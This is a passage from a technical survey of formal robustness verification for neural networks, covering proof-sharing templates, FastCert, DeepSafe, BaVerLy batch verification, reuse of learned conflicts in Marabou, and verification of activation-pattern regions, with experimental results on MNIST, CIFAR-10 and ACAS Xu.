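| 4 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

At layers 3 and 4, the speed-ups were already close to the limit, so better templates could have added little.

The second family covers geometric changes. A verifier cannot describe the set of all rotations of an image exactly, so it encloses the set in a simpler region. For a wide range of angles this region is too loose, so the verifier splits the range into small pieces and proves each one separately. Sprecher and colleagues applied proof sharing to rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with contrast changes of up to 10 per cent and brightness changes of up to 1 per cent. Das and colleagues later used the same setting and counted 64 queries per image for the coarsest split and 1,000 for the finest.

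With the coarsest split, 73.1 per cent of the queries matched, and the time fell from 3.06 to 1.87 seconds, a speed-up of 1.6. With the finest split, 94.9 per cent matched, and the time fell from 38.5 to 13.4 seconds, a speed-up of 2.9. Smaller pieces fit a template more easily, and the time spent building it is spread over more queries.

The researchers also tried a wider range, rotations of up to 40 degrees either way, split into 200 pieces. This is closer to transfer between different inputs, because most of the pieces do not contain the original image. They made the templates from ℓ∞ balls around evenly spaced rotations of the image. One template matched only 38.0 per cent of the pieces, and three matched 58.5 per cent. Using three templates cut the time from 11.79 to 8.34 seconds, a 1.4-fold speed-up. A proof about one rotated digit can therefore often save work on the same digit at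 another angle.

### Templates for new images

Proofs are harder to share between different images of the same digit. Sprecher and colleagues report that one image's abstract state rarely contains another's, and that when it does, it is often only in deep layers, where little verification work is left to skip. They therefore combine the abstract states of several similar images into one larger box.

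In a preliminary test, they grouped MNIST images with similar activations, such as six twos in a similar handwriting style. For each group, they took the smallest box containing all the abstract states at a hidden layer. The box also includes many activations that no image in the group produces, but the verifier still certified the whole box for 94 per cent of the groups. The space between similar images' activations was therefore usually safe, so a template might also cover an image outside the group.

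The full experiment builds templates before any test image arrives. The program propagates an ε-ball around each training image and keeps those it can verify. It sorts the resulting abstract states into clusters averaging about 50 images and encloses each cluster in a box. A box becomes a template if an exact solver can certify it. The program then merges pairs of templates whenever the solver can certify the merged box. Finally, it keeps up to 25 templates per digit and layer, choosing those that cover the most training images.

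Raw activation distance ignores the classification margin, so the clustering also takes the margin into account. For each pair of neighbouring abstract states, the solver searches the smallest box around both for the point where e, the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, is largest. The program then sets the distance between the two states to exp(e). If e is well below zero, the network predicts the correct class throughout the box and the distance is small, but if e is positive, the box contains a misclassified activation and the distance is large. Two activations therefore count as close when one template can cover both.

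Two refinements make the templates larger. Template expansion stretches a finished box by 5 per cent in every direction, up to ten times, as long as the box still verifies. The second refinement cuts pieces off a box that fails verification. The solver returns a misclassified point in the box, and the program adds a flat boundary that excludes that point but keeps the training images' abstract states inside. Sprecher and colleagues call a box with such cuts a star.

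They tested the templates on the whole MNIST test set, using a network with five layers of 100 neurons. The results below are for ε = 0.05, with templates at layers 3 and 4.

| Templates | Test regions matched | Time for 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 292 seconds |
| Expanded boxes | 60.6% | 241 seconds |
| Expanded stars | 65.2% | 247 seconds |

Up to 65.2 per cent of the regions around unseen images therefore fitted inside a template built from other images. Stars matched more often but saved less time, because each cut makes the check take longer. With ε = 0.1, the new regions were larger and fewer fitted, 49.2 per cent for boxes and 54.5 per cent for stars.

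This is good evidence that a verification result can carry over between different images of the same kind of object, and each match is a proof. But the best time is only 17 per cent below the original, a speed-up of 1.2, because matches came late in the network. About half of the box matches came at layer 3 and the rest at layer 4. If each of the five layers takes the same time, matches at these rates would save about 18 per cent even if checking for them took no time.

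The times also exclude building the templates, which requires many runs of an exact solver. The saving is about 5 milliseconds per test image. If building the templates took an hour, the network would have to process about 700,000 images to save that much time.

The network was also a favourable case, because the researchers trained it with a method designed to make verification easier, and its certified accuracy was 93 per cent at ε = 0.1. Even so, at least a quarter of the test images had certifiable regions at ε = 0.05 that no template covered.

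### Why matches become more common with depth

Match rates rise from layer to layer in all of these experiments, and it is tempting to read this as evidence that similar inputs' activations converge with depth. Das and colleagues also explain the high rates in later layers by saying that networks distil the meaning of the input. But a match depends on the widths of the boxes as well as on the distance between their centres. A query fits inside a template if, for every neuron,

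distance between the two centres + half-width of query ≤ half-width of template.

Suppose that for some neuron the centres are 1.0 apart, the query's half-width is 0.2 and the template's is 1.1. The query doesn't fit, because 1.0 + 0.2 is more than 1.1. If imprecision doubles both half-widths over the next few layers and the centres stay 1.0 apart, the query then fits, because 1.0 + 0.4 is less than 2.2, even though the activations are no closer.

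Sprecher and colleagues recognise that looser abstract states overlap more. They restrict their claim about similar inputs to regions where verification succeeds, reasoning that a very loose abstract state would make it fail. This limits the looseness but does not remove it, since a state can widen considerably before it reaches a decision boundary.

For patches, the match rates measure reuse between regions around the same image, not between different inputs. Every patch region contains the original image because the attacker may leave the square unchanged. The regions differ only in which pixels can vary, and a fully connected layer quickly reduces that difference by mixing the pixels. In a simplified example, a first-layer neuron gives each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels a weight of the same size, w. Repainting a 2 × 2 square can then shift the neuron's pre-activation by at most 4w. An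 ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 lets every pixel vary a little, so it can shift the pre-activation by up to about 78w, and the template's interval easily contains the query's. Few queries match at the first layer because real neurons give some pixels much more weight than others and the query has to fit for all 200 neurons. Later layers mix the pixels more thoroughly.

Convolutional layers mix pixels more slowly because each neuron receives values only from a small area of the previous layer. A patch can therefore affect some neurons strongly and leave others unchanged until late in the network. For this reason, Sprecher and colleagues expect proof sharing to work less well for convolutional networks.

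Das and colleagues compared a tighter verifier with a looser one by running the same queries with zonotopes and with intervals, which are looser, keeping the templates at layers 2 and 3. On one MNIST network, 57.8 per cent of the queries matched with zonotopes and 28.7 per cent with intervals. On one CIFAR-10 network, 46.3 per cent matched with zonotopes and 62.8 per cent with intervals. These rates do not settle which of the two explanations is right either, because a looser verifier widens the queries but also certifies a smaller initial ball from which to build the template. A more direct test would record the distance between the centres at each layer and divide it by the distance between class means.

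### When templates cost more than they save

Das and colleagues investigated when sharing is worthwhile, starting from a simple cost model. Suppose that a network has L layers, that each layer takes the verifier the same time, and that the templates are at layer k. A share ρ of the queries match. The speed-up over ordinary verification is then

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ × (L − k)/L),

where c is the overhead of building and checking templates, as a fraction of the time for an ordinary proof. A matched query skips the last L − k layers, and the fraction (L − k)/L is the share of the work that this saves.

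For a network with seven layers, templates at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.2, each match saves 5/7 of a proof. If 90 per cent of the queries match, the speed-up is 1/(1 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 5/7), or about 1.8. If only 10 per cent match, it is about 0.89, so verification is slower than without templates. Templates save time only if the match rate is above 0.2 × 7/5 = 0.28. At later layers, each match saves less, so a higher match rate is needed to recover the same overhead.

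| Template layer | Match rate needed to break even | Speed-up if 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 47% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 70% | 1.06 |
| 6 | Impossible | 0.93 |

The overhead consists of the time to run the check on each query and the time to build the templates, which is spread over all the queries. If building a template takes as long as ten ordinary proofs, spreading that time over 729 patch queries adds only 0.014 to c. If only one other image ever uses the template, building it adds 10 to c, and verifying that image takes about ten times as long as an ordinary proof. Reuse between images therefore saves time only when many images use the same stored template.

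### Unstable neurons

The cost model takes the match rate as given. Das and colleagues explain much of its variation by counting unstable neurons.

A neuron is unstable for a query if its pre-activation interval includes values on both sides of zero. If a template contains the query, the neuron's interval for the template contains its interval for the query, so the neuron is unstable for the template too. A template that covers many queries therefore has all of their unstable neurons. If there are too many unstable neurons, the verifier's bounds become too loose to certify the template.

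Whether the queries share unstable neurons matters more than how many each query has. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of 15 queries has 10 unstable ones. A template for all the queries needs 10 unstable neurons if every query has the same 10, and 150 if no two queries share any.

Das and colleagues measure this with the share of jointly stable neurons, the fraction of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a proportion p of the queries. In the example with shared unstable neurons, the share is 95 per cent for every p. In the other example, every neuron is stable in at least 14 of the 15 queries, so the share is 100 per cent at p = 0.9 but falls to 25 per cent at p = 1. A steep drop as p rises means that different neurons are unstable in different queries, and that a template must become much less precise to cover more queries.

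The researchers measured joint stability and match rates in six MNIST networks and six CIFAR-10 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. For each network, they generated 1,000 random queries for each of 100 images, allowing 1 to 30 pixels to change arbitrarily. They also tested patches and, on MNIST, geometric changes. In nearly all cases, layers with more jointly stable neurons had higher match rates. At the first layer, joint stability usually fell quickly as p rose, and very few queries matched.

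The training method made a large difference to match rates. Networks with standard or adversarial training generally had lower rates than the four networks trained for certification. This gap was clearest in the early layers on MNIST and held throughout the network on CIFAR-10. Certified training encourages tight bounds over whole regions, which also helps templates fit. Match rates still varied among the networks with certified training. At layer 2 on MNIST, roughly 80 per cent of the queries matched in one of them and less than 60 per cent in another.

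Joint stability isn't sufficient for a match. The CIFAR-10 networks with standard and adversarial training had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers, but few queries matched. For example, a neuron that is on for every input in both regions is stable in both, but its values may lie between 1 and 2 in the template and between 5 and 6 in the query, so the intervals don't even overlap.

A template can also be useful without covering every query. In one MNIST network, joint stability fell at the strictest values of p, but 60 to 80 per cent of queries matched from layer 2 onwards.

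### FastCert

Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that decides for each image whether to use templates and where to put them. For every candidate layer, it builds one, two or four templates, tries them on 200 sample queries, and compares the observed match rate with the break-even rate from the cost model. If no layer reaches its break-even rate, FastCert runs the ordinary verifier. The match-rate estimates varied considerably with fewer than about 150 samples but were stable at around 200.

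The test considered attackers who can change any three pixels of an image. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so recent verifiers cover them with larger sets, some of which contain 100 pixels or more. If the network is robust to changes in a larger set, it is also robust to changes in any three pixels within that set. Das and colleagues tested 48 combinations of two programs that generate these robustness queries, two abstract domains (zonotopes and intervals) and twelve networks. They ran 750,000 queries on each network, 75,000 for each of ten images.

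They compared FastCert with the earlier practice of placing one template at each of layers 2 and 3. These fixed templates made verification up to 1.91 times as fast as using no templates, but in some cases slowed it down by as much as 14 per cent. The table gives examples with zonotopes and one of the query generators, with all speed-ups relative to using no templates.

| Network | Matched, fixed templates | Matched, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed templates | Speed-up, FastCert |
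|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, trained against patches | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained against patches | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the fixed templates were at the wrong layers, and moving them made proof sharing speed up verification instead of slowing it down. For the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, no template placement helped, and FastCert mostly just avoided wasted checks. In the convolutional network, the verifier could reuse results only in the linear layers at the end, so even a high match rate saved little.

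Across all 48 combinations, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed templates, and it was faster in 46. Its 24 speed-ups for the query generator in the table average about 1.24 compared with using no templates. When sharing could not help, FastCert slowed verification by an average of 1.6 per cent, and the fixed templates by 10.1 per cent.

These gains are relative to fast, incomplete verifiers that analyse each region in a single pass. In the patch experiment of Sprecher and colleagues, an ordinary proof took about 3 milliseconds. Some queries take a complete verifier 1,000 seconds, most of which it spends splitting the region into cases. A match would save far more time on these queries, but a region that is difficult to verify is also less likely to fit inside a template that a fast verifier can certify.

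Das and colleagues varied the queries on a single image. They did not test whether templates carry over from one image to another, but suggest this for further work. The offline MNIST experiment indicates that different images need many more templates. With boxes at layers 3 and 4 and ε = 0.05, one template per digit and layer matched 20.7 per cent of the test regions, three matched 39.3 per cent and 25 matched 59.2 per cent. For patches on a single image, one template at each of two layers matched 94.1 per cent. Two sevens in different handwriting probably also differ more in their unstable neurons than two altered copies of the same seven, which would make a common template harder to certify. Measuring which neurons are jointly stable across a set of similar images would show how much the images' stable neurons differ, and so indicate in advance whether a shared template is likely to help.

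## Verifying similar inputs together

Proof sharing stores a result and reuses it when a later query fits. When verifying a whole test set, however, the verifier has every input at the start, so it can group similar inputs and try to prove each group in one run.

### One region for a whole cluster

The simplest version draws a single region around several similar inputs. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) chooses these regions with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters, assigning each point to the one with the nearest mean. It starts with one cluster per class. If a cluster contains inputs with different labels, it runs k-means again inside that cluster, repeating until every cluster has a single label.

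The region for a cluster is a ball around its mean. The radius is the members' average distance from the mean rather than the largest, because data are often sparse at the edge of a cluster and the true labels there may differ. Some members therefore lie outside the ball.

The researchers rank the clusters by density (the number of members divided by the radius) and pass the densest to Reluplex, a complete verifier. For each wrong label, Reluplex searches the ball for a point where that label scores at least as high as the cluster's own. If it rules out every wrong label, the network gives the whole ball one class. Ruling out only some of them can still be useful. For example, it could show that a traffic-light classifier never labels green as red in the ball, even if it sometimes labels green as yellow.

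The experiment used one network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network takes five numbers, such as the distance and angle of the other aircraft, and chooses one of five turning advisories. About 2.66 million labelled inputs formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member, averaging 375 inputs each. With a limit of 12 hours per cluster, Reluplex proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters safe against every wrong label. It proved another 9 safe against some labels before time ran out, reached no result on 3, and found counterexamples in 6. The paper does not account for the other 4.

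The same method failed on MNIST. The 60,000 training images formed 4,524 clusters with an average of about 13 images, and another 3,029 images were left alone. Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters and proved none of them safe. It found a counterexample for every wrong digit in eight clusters, and for all but one wrong digit in the other two.

One likely reason for the difference is the number of values in each input. With five values, millions of examples can fill the space densely enough for a small ball to hold many of them. With 784 pixels, a ball wide enough to hold several images also holds a vast number of altered images, and the network misclassifies some of them.

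The ACAS Xu regions are also smaller than their radii suggest. The researchers formed the clusters with ℓ2 distance, but Reluplex cannot express that norm, so they verified an ℓ1 ball of the same radius, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates. In five dimensions, the ℓ1 ball has only about 5 per cent of the volume of the ℓ2 ball, so it may leave out many of the inputs that define the cluster.

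The network assigns the proved class to any new input inside a proved region, and the r − d rule gives that input a certified ball of its own. Whether the class is correct depends on the assumption that all points so close to the mean share a true label, which Reluplex cannot check. For the 18 safe ACAS Xu clusters, Gopinath and colleagues asked experts on the system, who confirmed the result.

### Joining small balls inside the network

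BaVerLy, a tool by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, takes a set of inputs of one class and a radius ε. It keeps a separate small ball around each input and joins the balls only at a hidden layer. It extends MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and like MIPVerify it is sound and complete.

1. It runs every input through the network and records the activation pattern. Inputs that the network misclassifies drop out.
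2. It chooses the layer at which to join the balls. For a convolutional network this is the last convolutional layer. For a fully connected network, BaVerLy verifies one random input for each candidate layer and keeps the layer that gave the shortest time.
3. It arranges the inputs in a tree, so that inputs with a small Hamming distance between their activation patterns sit on the same branch.
4. It picks a batch size and takes a branch with at most that many inputs.
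5. It analyses each ball separately up to the chosen layer, which gives one box of activations per ball.
6. It searches all the boxes at once for a point that the remaining layers assign to another class. If there is none, every ball in the batch is robust.
7. If there is one, BaVerLy identifies the ball whose box contains the point and verifies that ball alone through the whole network. It then removes the ball from the batch and continues the search on the rest.

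The obvious way to join the boxes in step 6 would be to take the smallest box around all of them, as Sprecher and colleagues do for templates that cover several images. BaVerLy uses the exact union instead. Each ball j gets a binary variable Iⱼ, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. For every neuron m at the joining layer, the activation zₘ must satisfy, for every j,

zₘ ≥ lⱼₘ × Iⱼ and zₘ ≤ uⱼₘ × Iⱼ + Mₘ × (1 − Iⱼ).

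Here lⱼₘ and uⱼₘ are the lower and upper ends of ball j's interval for that neuron, and Mₘ is the largest upper end in the batch. The constraints for the ball with Iⱼ = 1 keep zₘ within that ball's interval. The constraints for the other balls require only that zₘ lies between 0 and Mₘ, which is true anyway after a ReLU. Because the same Iⱼ is used for every neuron, a point cannot take one coordinate from the first ball's box and another from the second's.

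The small example network shows the difference this makes. Its margin of class A over class B is a₁ − 2a₂, and all the balls have radius 0.1.

| Region at the hidden layer | Range of a₁ | Range of a₂ | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box for the ball around (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Box for the ball around (1.0, 0.5) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Smallest box around both | 0.8 to 1.7 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.4 |
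| Exact union of both | as in the first two rows | as in the first two rows | 0.1 |
| Box for the ball around (0.9, 0.4) | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.1 |

Searching the union proves the first two balls robust together, but neither can be proved with the smallest box around them. If the third ball is added to the batch, the search finds (1.1, 0.6), which leads to class B and lies only in the third ball's box. No input in that ball produces this point, because a₁ = 1.1 requires the input (0.8, 0.3) and a₂ = 0.6 requires (1.0, 0.3). BaVerLy then verifies the third ball alone and finds a true lowest margin of 0.1, so that ball is robust too. It sets the third ball's variable to 0, and the search over the other two finds no point that leads to class B. Removing a ball only shrinks the region, so the solver can continue without rechecking what it has already ruled out.

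### Why differing neuron states add cost

The union is exact at the joining layer, but after that layer the verifier computes one interval per neuron for the whole batch. If a neuron is on for one image and off for another, its interval includes both signs, so the neuron is unstable and the solver may have to consider both states. The Hamming distance between two images' activation patterns counts the neurons that are certain to be unstable when the images are verified together.

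Much depends on whether the balls share their unstable neurons, as Das and colleagues found for templates. If four balls have the same ten unstable neurons, the joint search faces about 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations of states, as many as for a single ball, but if each ball has a different ten, it faces over a trillion. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but a badly chosen batch can easily take longer to verify than its members would separately.

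Hamming distance only estimates the extra work of verifying two images together. A neuron that differs between the images may already have been unstable in one of the balls, so joining them does not add an unstable neuron. A neuron can also have the same state for both images and be unstable in both balls.

A further mismatch arises in convolutional networks because BaVerLy compares activation patterns over all the ReLU neurons, but only those after the joining layer take part in the joint search. In ConvSmall, one of the MNIST networks in the experiments, that is 100 of 3,604 neurons, so the Hamming distance mostly reflects neurons that BaVerLy analyses separately for each ball.

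### What grouping saves

The main experiment compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify running on one ball at a time, using sets of 100 images from one class, for four classes per network. All the networks were adversarially trained. The 5×100 and 6×100 networks have five and six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The times below are totals over the four classes.

| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | One by one | BaVerLy | Speed-up, by class |
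|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 0.03 | 118.3 hours | 41.9 hours | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.05 | 8.3 hours | 5.0 hours | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| MNIST, 5×100 | 500 | 0.03 | 57.2 hours | 22.6 hours | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| MNIST, 6×100 | 600 | 0.03 | 74.8 hours | 32.5 hours | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 7,144 | 0.001 | 11.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 1.8 to 2.4 |

The average speed-up was 2.3×. The largest was 4.1×, for images of the digit 1 on the 5×100 network, where 96 of the 100 balls were robust and the time fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. On the same network, the speed-ups for twos and threes were 1.5× and 1.7×, and fewer than 80 balls were robust. Every ball that fails in a batch needs its own full run, so grouping helps most when nearly all the balls in a group are robust.

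Some of BaVerLy's speedup may not depend on the inputs being similar. It cuts the network in two and analyses the second part starting from a box, which is easier than following every dependency from the pixels to the output and would speed up many proofs even in batches of one. Grouping saves more time because the bounds for the later neurons, each of which can require solving an optimisation problem, are computed once per batch instead of once per ball.

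Testing sets of different sizes helps separate the two effects. At a radius of 0.00001, the time per ball on the convolutional networks fell by a factor of 3.3 to 3.5 when the set grew from 10 images to as many as 1,000. These networks always use the same cut, so the improvement must come from the grouping. A larger set contains closer matches and gives BaVerLy more chances to learn which batch sizes work.

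BaVerLy treats choosing the batch size as a multi-armed bandit problem, where the reward is the number of balls proved in the batch per unit of time. It usually tries sizes that have had high rewards and occasionally tries others. When the researchers replaced this with random sizes of up to 16, verification took 4.5 times as long on ConvMed and about 1.5 times as long on ConvSmall and 5×100. In the main experiment, they capped batches at 4 images for the ConvMed networks and 8 for the others, even when a hundred images of the same digit were available.

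On the 5×100 network, joining the balls after the first layer was fastest for all three digits tested. For ones, it took 2.7 hours, compared with 7.0 hours after the fourth layer. Similar inputs might have their closest activations deep in the network, but a later join leaves more of the network to analyse separately for each ball. Here, that extra analysis took more time than any gain in similarity saved.

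Joining the balls at the input worked very badly. The researchers tried it on 100 images of the digit zero with ConvSmall and ε = 0.05, using the smallest box around each batch of balls and no step for removing a suspect ball. In 10 hours, this version processed about three-quarters of the images and proved at most 2 robust. BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours. The two versions differ in the layer where they join the balls, the shape of the joined region and the handling of failures, so the comparison does not show how much each matters. But joining at the input was likely to give a poor result, because the closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart and a box around two such images contains every pixel-by-pixel mixture of them.

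### How well activation patterns predict a good batch

Grouping by activation pattern had only a small advantage over grouping by appearance. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tested this on the CIFAR-10 network by replacing the Hamming distance with SSIM and LPIPS, using 100 images from each of three classes.

| Class | Activation patterns | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64.3 minutes | 72.3 minutes | 69.3 minutes |
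| Second | 118.6 minutes | 135.3 minutes | 154.8 minutes |
| Third | 52.2 minutes | 57.4 minutes | 58.2 minutes |

Verification was 1.13 times as fast on average when batches were chosen by activation pattern. This method was the fastest in all three classes, but the test used one network, with an accuracy of only 48 per cent. Image similarity was almost as good a guide as the network's neuron states, at least for choosing batches.

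In another test, on ConvSmall, the researchers found no correlation between the time taken to verify a batch and the largest Hamming distance between any two of its members. They built batches of random sizes from all the test images of zeros and ones. Batches of ones with a largest distance of 70 took anywhere from one to nine minutes, whereas batches of eight ones took four to six minutes whatever their distance. The time depended far more on the number of balls in a batch than on how different they were.

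The argument about unstable neurons could still hold despite this. BaVerLy had already chosen each batch from the closest available images, so the plot included no very mismatched batches. And in ConvSmall, nearly all the neurons that the distance counts lie before the join. A distance that counted only the later neurons might predict the time better, and it would take no extra computation.

Images whose balls dropped out of a batch also tended to have smaller margins than images whose balls BaVerLy proved as part of a batch. At least half of the balls that dropped out were not robust. Keeping images with small margins out of the batches could avoid some failed searches, although the researchers did not try this.

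### Comparison with shared certificates

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compare their results for BaVerLy with those for shared certificates, which use stored templates. They report that BaVerLy decides every input and is at least 1.4 times as fast as its baseline, while shared certificates decide 63 per cent of the inputs and are at most 1.21 times as fast as theirs. BaVerLy's baseline is MIPVerify, which is slow and complete, whereas the baseline for shared certificates is DeepZ, which is fast and incomplete.

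The 63 per cent figure also reflects the limits of DeepZ, not of sharing. On ConvSmall with ε = 0.1, the network classified 88 of the first 100 test images correctly. DeepZ could prove 56 of these robust, while BaVerLy showed that 69 were. DeepZ's bounds are too loose to prove the other 13. The remaining 19 images are not robust, which DeepZ cannot establish.

In absolute terms, the template method is much faster. Sprecher and colleagues needed about 24 milliseconds per test image on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, not counting the time to build the templates. BaVerLy needed about 200 seconds per image on its own network of that size. The networks, radii and machines differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of 8,000. Which method is better depends on whether the user needs a definite answer for every input or a quick proof for most of them. Templates also work for inputs that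 arrive later, whereas BaVerLy forms its batches from inputs given in advance.

### Reusing learned conflicts

A complete verifier can also reuse information from an earlier search. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, added this ability to Marabou, a complete verifier that handles unstable neurons by splitting. Marabou analyses one case with a neuron fixed as on and another with it fixed as off. If the bounds are still too loose, it fixes another neuron.

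Sometimes the bounds show that no counterexample exists with, say, neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off. The verifier records this combination as a conflict. In a later query on the same network, a logic solver compares the neurons fixed so far with the recorded conflicts. If the fixed neurons match a whole conflict, the verifier skips that branch. If neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is still open, the solver sets neuron 8 to on, since any counterexample in that branch must have it on, and this tightens the bounds.

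A conflict remains valid if the new query refines the old one. A query consists of a region of inputs and a set of undesired outputs, and it refines another query if both its region and its undesired outputs lie inside the other's. If some input in the smaller region had the forbidden combination of neuron states and an undesired output, it would also lie in the larger region and its output would be undesired under the old query, but the first search ruled out any such input.

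Suppose the verifier searches a ball of radius 0.15 around (0.6, 0.4) in the small network's input space for an input where B scores at least as high as A. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.1 on A's margin over B, which is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on the second neuron. With that neuron on, the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.2, which is at least 0.2 in the ball. With it off, the margin is a₁, which is at least 0.7. Neither case contains such an input, so both are conflicts, and they remain conflicts in any region inside this ball.

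These conflicts do not hold elsewhere. Around (0.85, 0.15), the second neuron is on and the network outputs class B. If the verifier reused both conflicts for a ball around that input, it would skip both cases and wrongly certify class A.

In this example, reuse inside the ball would also be pointless, because proving the whole ball already certifies every smaller region inside it. Inherited conflicts help only when the larger query ended with a counterexample or ran out of time.

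Elsaleh and colleagues tested tasks where this happens often. The first was to find the largest robust radius around each of 1,000 MNIST images by trying a series of radii. Each query inherited conflicts only from queries with larger radii. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The second task was to verify safety conditions for a neural network that controls a docking spacecraft. When a query timed out, the verifier cut its region in half and gave each half the conflicts found so far. Over 491 queries, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up.

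A third task was to find a minimal set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Reusing conflicts produced small sets sooner but made little difference to the final size, which averaged 844 features with reuse and 849 without.

### Two inputs and an enclosing region

None of these tasks transfers conflicts between balls around two different inputs. Two balls of the same radius generally do not contain each other, so neither query refines the other. The MNIST balls in the BaVerLy experiments do not even overlap. A conflict excludes counterexamples only in the region where the verifier found it, so similarity between the images does not justify reusing it in another ball.

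A verifier could avoid this by first searching a region that encloses both balls. If both images have the same class, each ball's query would refine the query for the larger region, so both could inherit its conflicts. This would be sound, but there are reasons to doubt that it would save time.

Suppose that two images differ by 0.33 in each of ten pixels and are otherwise identical, and that ε is 0.1. In each of those pixels, the smallest box around both balls is 0.53 wide, while each ball is 0.2 wide, so the two balls together fill only about one part in 8,500 of the box. The verifier would spend nearly all its effort on inputs outside both balls. It might also quickly find a counterexample among those inputs and stop, leaving few conflicts to pass on. In the spacecraft task, by contrast, the two halves fill the original region, so all the early work is relevant. Joining balls at the input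 of ConvSmall also worked poorly, which suggests that enclosing boxes are hard to verify, though that test did not reuse conflicts.

Enclosing the two sets at a hidden layer looks more promising. The layers after that one form a network of their own, so the same theorem applies to them. Conflicts found among the later neurons while searching one box of activations also hold for any box inside it. So even if a template is too large to verify, a query that fits inside it could reuse the conflicts from the failed attempt. Elsaleh and colleagues did not test this.

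### When the input domain grows or shifts

The set of inputs that a deployed system must handle changes over time. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) considers this problem for networks used in automated driving. Engineers verify such a network over a stated domain of inputs, then discover inputs outside it and have to enlarge the domain. They may also fine-tune the network, which changes its weights slightly.

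The engineers can reuse a Lipschitz constant, for example. Suppose that a verifier has shown that an output never exceeds 0.8 on the old domain, that the safety limit is 1.0, and that the Lipschitz constant is 10. Every input within 0.02 of the old domain then gives an output of at most 0.8 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.0, so the engineers can enlarge the domain by that much without a new search. Beyond that distance, the old proof no longer guarantees that the output stays within the limit. In the best case the paper reports, reusing earlier results cut the time for the new proof to 0.16 per cent of the original. The saving depends on how much margin the first proof left.

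*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) addresses verification that must keep pace with a running system. Its base method encloses all possible outputs in a simpler set, checks that set against the specification, and divides the problem when the enclosure is too loose. The paper speeds this up by using the dependence between successive problems. One natural way to do so is to start with the division that worked for the previous problem. The verifier still has to check every piece, so a poor starting division can slow verification but can't make the answer wrong.

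BaVerLy's grouping by similarity is safe for the same reason. BaVerLy uses similarity only to choose which balls to try together, and the solver then reaches a verdict on each, so two images with nearly identical activation patterns can still receive different verdicts. The drawback is that every input still requires substantial computation. Even at the best speed-up of 4.1, each ball took about a quarter of the time it would have taken alone.

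## Verifying a pattern of activations instead of a ball

BaVerLy uses activation patterns to choose which balls to verify together, but its proofs are still about balls. Other researchers verify the pattern itself. They treat inputs as similar if a chosen set of neurons is in the same on/off state for all of them, and prove that the network gives every such input the same class, however much their pixels differ. The result applies to any new input whose activations match the pattern.

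### Inputs that share a full pattern

Suppose that a pattern fixes the state of every ReLU neuron. A neuron that is on passes its value through unchanged, and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so nothing non-linear remains. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) expresses this with a diagonal matrix S for each layer, which has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. A network with two hidden layers then computes

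N(x) = W₃S₂(W₂S₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

With S₁ and S₂ fixed, this is a single affine function, meaning a matrix times x plus a constant vector.

The inputs that share the pattern form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region with no dents. Researchers call these polytopes linear regions. Fixing the state of a first-layer neuron puts a linear inequality on x. Once all the first-layer states are fixed, the first layer's outputs are linear in x, so fixing the state of a second-layer neuron also puts a linear inequality on x, and so on through the network. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proves this by induction.

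To check that a class holds throughout a linear region, a solver minimises that class's score minus a rival's, subject to one inequality per neuron. This is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently without splitting into cases. The table shows this check on the small example network, for inputs between 0 and 1.

| Pattern | Condition on the input | A minus B | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
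| First neuron on, second off | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 | x₁ + x₂ | Always above 0 | Class A throughout |
| Both neurons on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0.1 | −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.2 | −0.8, at (1, 0) | Both classes occur |

The pattern in the top row certifies class A for 59.5 per cent of the unit square, compared with 4 per cent for the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4). But a full pattern doesn't always determine the class. Both neurons are on at (0.6, 0.4), which the network assigns to A, and at (0.85, 0.15), which it assigns to B. Gopinath and colleagues therefore add the desired output as another inequality, here −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.2 > 0. The region stays convex and contains (0.6, 0.4) but not (0.85, 0.15).

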